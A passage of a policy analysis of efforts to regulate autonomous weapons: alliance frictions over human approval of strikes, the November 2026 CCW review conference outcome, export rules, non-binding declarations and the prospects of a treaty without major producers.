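Assembling a foreign design under licence is easier but may give the country little control, because a local factory can build the airframe and still receive the software as a finished file that its engineers can't read. A country with some good programmers and little money might do better to import a simple airframe and write the part of the software that decides when the drone may attack. The recognition model would be much harder to replace.

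Making these weapons at home also doesn't guarantee more human control. The country's own officials and generals would decide whether to keep a human in control, and they may want to remove the human for the same reasons as anyone else.

### When allies have different rules

Countries that host foreign forces can restrict which weapons those forces keep there. After Britain joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, it had the United States remove its stocks from British territory by the end of 2010. Germany joined the same treaty, but in 2024 the German broadcaster ARD reported that the United States had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany. A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors can't see which mode a stored drone will use after it takes off.

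Foreign forces can also use a host country's territory without firing anything from it. Two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike asked German courts to make the government act against the use of Ramstein air base to relay drone signals. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. Under that test, one mistaken strike by an allied drone would probably not oblige a host government to act.

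Fighting alongside an ally raises a different problem. Suppose B and its ally, state E, are defending the same river. B requires a person to approve every strike, while E lets its drones attack any military vehicle they recognize inside a chosen area. The two armies share a network that assigns each target to whichever drone can strike soonest.

One of B's scouting drones sees twelve enemy lorries crossing a bridge, which will take them two minutes. B's only available operator needs 30 seconds to check and approve each strike, so she can approve four. The network assigns the other eight lorries to E's drones, which can strike without approval. Two thirds of the strikes therefore happen without anyone approving them, although B's soldiers have followed their rule every time and B's drone found all the targets. The stricter B's checks are, the more strikes the network assigns to E.

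B could label its data so that the network passes it only to weapons with a person approving each strike. But some of the eight lorries would then get across, and they might be carrying soldiers who will attack B's troops. In past air campaigns, allies often had a "red card", which let each ally's officer in the joint headquarters withdraw that country's aircraft from a strike. A red card would let B keep its drones out of an attack but not stop E's. The simplest solution is probably to give each army its own stretch of river, which would also reduce the danger that E's drones mistake B's lorries for the enemy's.

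If B's rule came from a treaty, its lawyers would also have to decide what help B could give E. A clause in the cluster munitions treaty lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, but members may not use them or expressly request them when they alone choose the munition. Under a similar clause, B could probably share its pictures of the bridge with E, but could not specifically ask for a strike by drones that need no approval. A commander whose position was about to fall might ask for "any available support" and leave the choice to E.

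### How the Geneva talks ended in a compromise

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree on a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. They adopted the most recent one in 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, links the long gap since then to the practice of deciding by consensus, which lets any state block a decision.

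In 2023 fourteen governments, including Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and the Philippines, proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. But that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked the expert group only to agree on "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These included 66 parties to the convention, just over half of its membership, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

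On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations", with 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. Løvold names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. The vote shows that few governments openly oppose negotiations, but support for a strict treaty is weaker than the total suggests. The resolution called for "an instrument" without requiring a binding one, so governments could vote for it whether they wanted a ban or mild guidelines.

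Opponents could lose that vote in New York and still block a treaty in Geneva. The convention's parties met there from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Roughly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. Jurist cites a count of 98, which includes countries that were only open to negotiating such rules.

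The United States wanted a non-binding document. It argued that governments could apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions", according to the United Nations transcript. Some formal meetings were cancelled during the conference because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

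The main proposals differed in timing as well as legal force, according to the account of the conference papers in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
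| Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on the subject | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and the parties had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

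Under the decision, the expert group has two years to draw up, by consensus, an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group must also consider whether that law needs further development. It will first meet on 1–5 March 2027. In 2028 it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group also adopts its report by consensus, so a single government can block that recommendation.

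Thöni called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The decision goes further than the 2023 decision because the experts will now write the instrument. But they took 30 days of formal meetings to agree on its elements and have only 20 for the remaining work, including the questions they could not settle before.

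### Would the new rules cover exports?

The agreed elements probably contain no rule on exports, although an earlier draft did. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of war. The draft made an exception for the few that an army might need for training or for developing countermeasures.

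On 3 September 2026, the Dutch chair of the UN's expert group on emerging technologies removed a paragraph from the group's draft report, a day before the group finished. The chair explained, according to an automatic transcript (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The chair added that the subject might return in future negotiations.

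This was almost certainly the paragraph on transfers, because it had come directly after the other prohibitions, as the transfer rule did in December, and Austria's delegate said it covered "manufacturing and other issues". Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal. Armenia's delegate would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons reaching someone other than the intended buyer. Armenia had a particular reason to care, because Azerbaijan had used imported Israeli drones against it in 2020. The paragraph apparently stayed out of the final report, since Austria complained a week later about "important paragraphs deleted". The November conference then endorsed the report's elements.

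Even if the rule had survived, exporters could have kept selling nearly everything they sell now, because it covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. An army can lawfully use a Harpy against radars in open country, or a drone with no "confirm" lock over a road closed to civilians. A producer state could have allowed both sales without asking how the buyer planned to use the weapons.

The December draft would also have given importers more duties than rights. Under the draft, states acquiring a weapon should check that it is legal, test it in realistic conditions and make sure that operators understand its limits. But it only encouraged governments to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. B would therefore have to find out whether its new drone could recognize buses, while A's company could keep its test results secret. In the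 2027 and 2028 talks, importers would probably gain more from a duty on exporters to share test results than from another general statement about human control.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023, the United States launched its own set of non-binding principles, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Its commitments cover developing, deploying and using military AI, but don't expressly cover selling it.

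Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Its current status is uncertain. NSPM-11 cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, but the declaration is older and separate from that memorandum. Even if it formally remains in place, it has little force unless American officials want to promote it.

A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them, Reuters reported.

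The United States refused to endorse voluntary rules in A Coruña, Spain, then argued in Geneva nine months later that such rules are faster and more flexible than treaties. If that is its main objection to treaties, it should find voluntary rules easy to accept. American officials may have disliked the particular wording in A Coruña. But governments that agree to a non-binding instrument in 2028 as a compromise can't be sure that the United States will endorse it.

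### Why importers disagree

Countries that don't make these weapons have no common position, because they expect different wars. Costa Rica, a sponsor of the 2023 draft protocol, abolished its army in 1948. It gives up nothing by banning a weapon it wouldn't buy, and a ban might protect it. A government that is fighting insurgents and is short of soldiers may see an imported drone as one of the few ways to watch a large territory.

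Some governments are in both positions. Nigeria co-sponsored the same draft protocol, but it has fought jihadist groups for years and is reportedly due to host Norinco arms factories. A government can consistently want armed drones that people operate and oppose ones that choose their own targets. The growing African drone trade shows demand for remotely piloted weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that buyers want to remove the operator.

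The details of the proposed limits also affect importers unequally. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to attacking objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only because of how people use them. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again when a weapon strikes it.

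These limits would leave legal the autonomous weapons that are most useful to a country that fears an invasion by tanks. But a government fighting rebels who use motorcycles and ordinary pickup trucks would have almost no targets it could legally attack with such weapons. An operator would still have to choose each target, as the ICRC intends. The danger of mistakes is also greatest in these wars, because the rebels' trucks look like civilians' trucks.

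The same government has reasons to want the ban. The ICRC warns that armed groups could acquire or modify weapons that target people, and that police might use them outside war. An army that imports such drones may later lose some to the rebels, who would be even less likely than the army to follow rules on when to use them.

A threatened country may also leave a treaty it has already joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty against antipersonnel landmines, because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. None of them was a major producer of mines. If a country joined a ban on autonomous weapons and its most dangerous neighbour did not, its parliament could vote to leave for the same reason.

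### A treaty without the main producers

Governments that want a stricter treaty than consensus allows can negotiate one elsewhere. Governments banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate talks, after failing to get a ban under the convention. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider such a route for autonomous weapons.

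The case against a treaty without the main military powers is that it would not cover the weapons most likely to kill without human approval. 日本時事新聞 argues that it would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The United States might also stop taking part in the Geneva talks if most other governments moved elsewhere. Those talks at least require American, Russian and Chinese officials to explain to other governments what they mean by human control.

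Staying in Geneva doesn't solve this problem, however, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The United States and Russia could spend two years weakening the text and then decline to join. Both countries and China joined the convention's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which gives some reason to hope they would join this one. But no army depended on those lasers when governments banned them, whereas many armies already depend on drones, and some expect to need drones that can attack without a radio link.

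The landmine treaty is the best evidence that a ban can work without the largest military powers. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still make them or keep the right to. Legal trade between governments has almost ended. Yet Russia has used the mines heavily in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send some to Ukrainian forces. The treaty evidently changed what many countries made and sold, but it did much less to restrain countries at war that had never accepted it.

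A ban on autonomous attacks would be harder to verify than one on landmines, so the treaty's members would need a rule about equipment as well as conduct. They could agree to buy and host only drones with a "confirm" lock that their own inspectors had tested. They wouldn't need the consent of the United States, Russia or China to do this. If enough importers joined, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to offer the lock, and the cost per drone would fall, as it does with joint purchasing.

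Such a treaty would work best among countries that buy many drones and are not at war. Its members would have to decide whether the rule still applies when one of them is attacked by an enemy that uses heavy jamming and has no such rule. An exception for self-defence may lead members to remove the lock in the wars where it matters most, but without one, some of the countries most likely to face these weapons will probably refuse to join.
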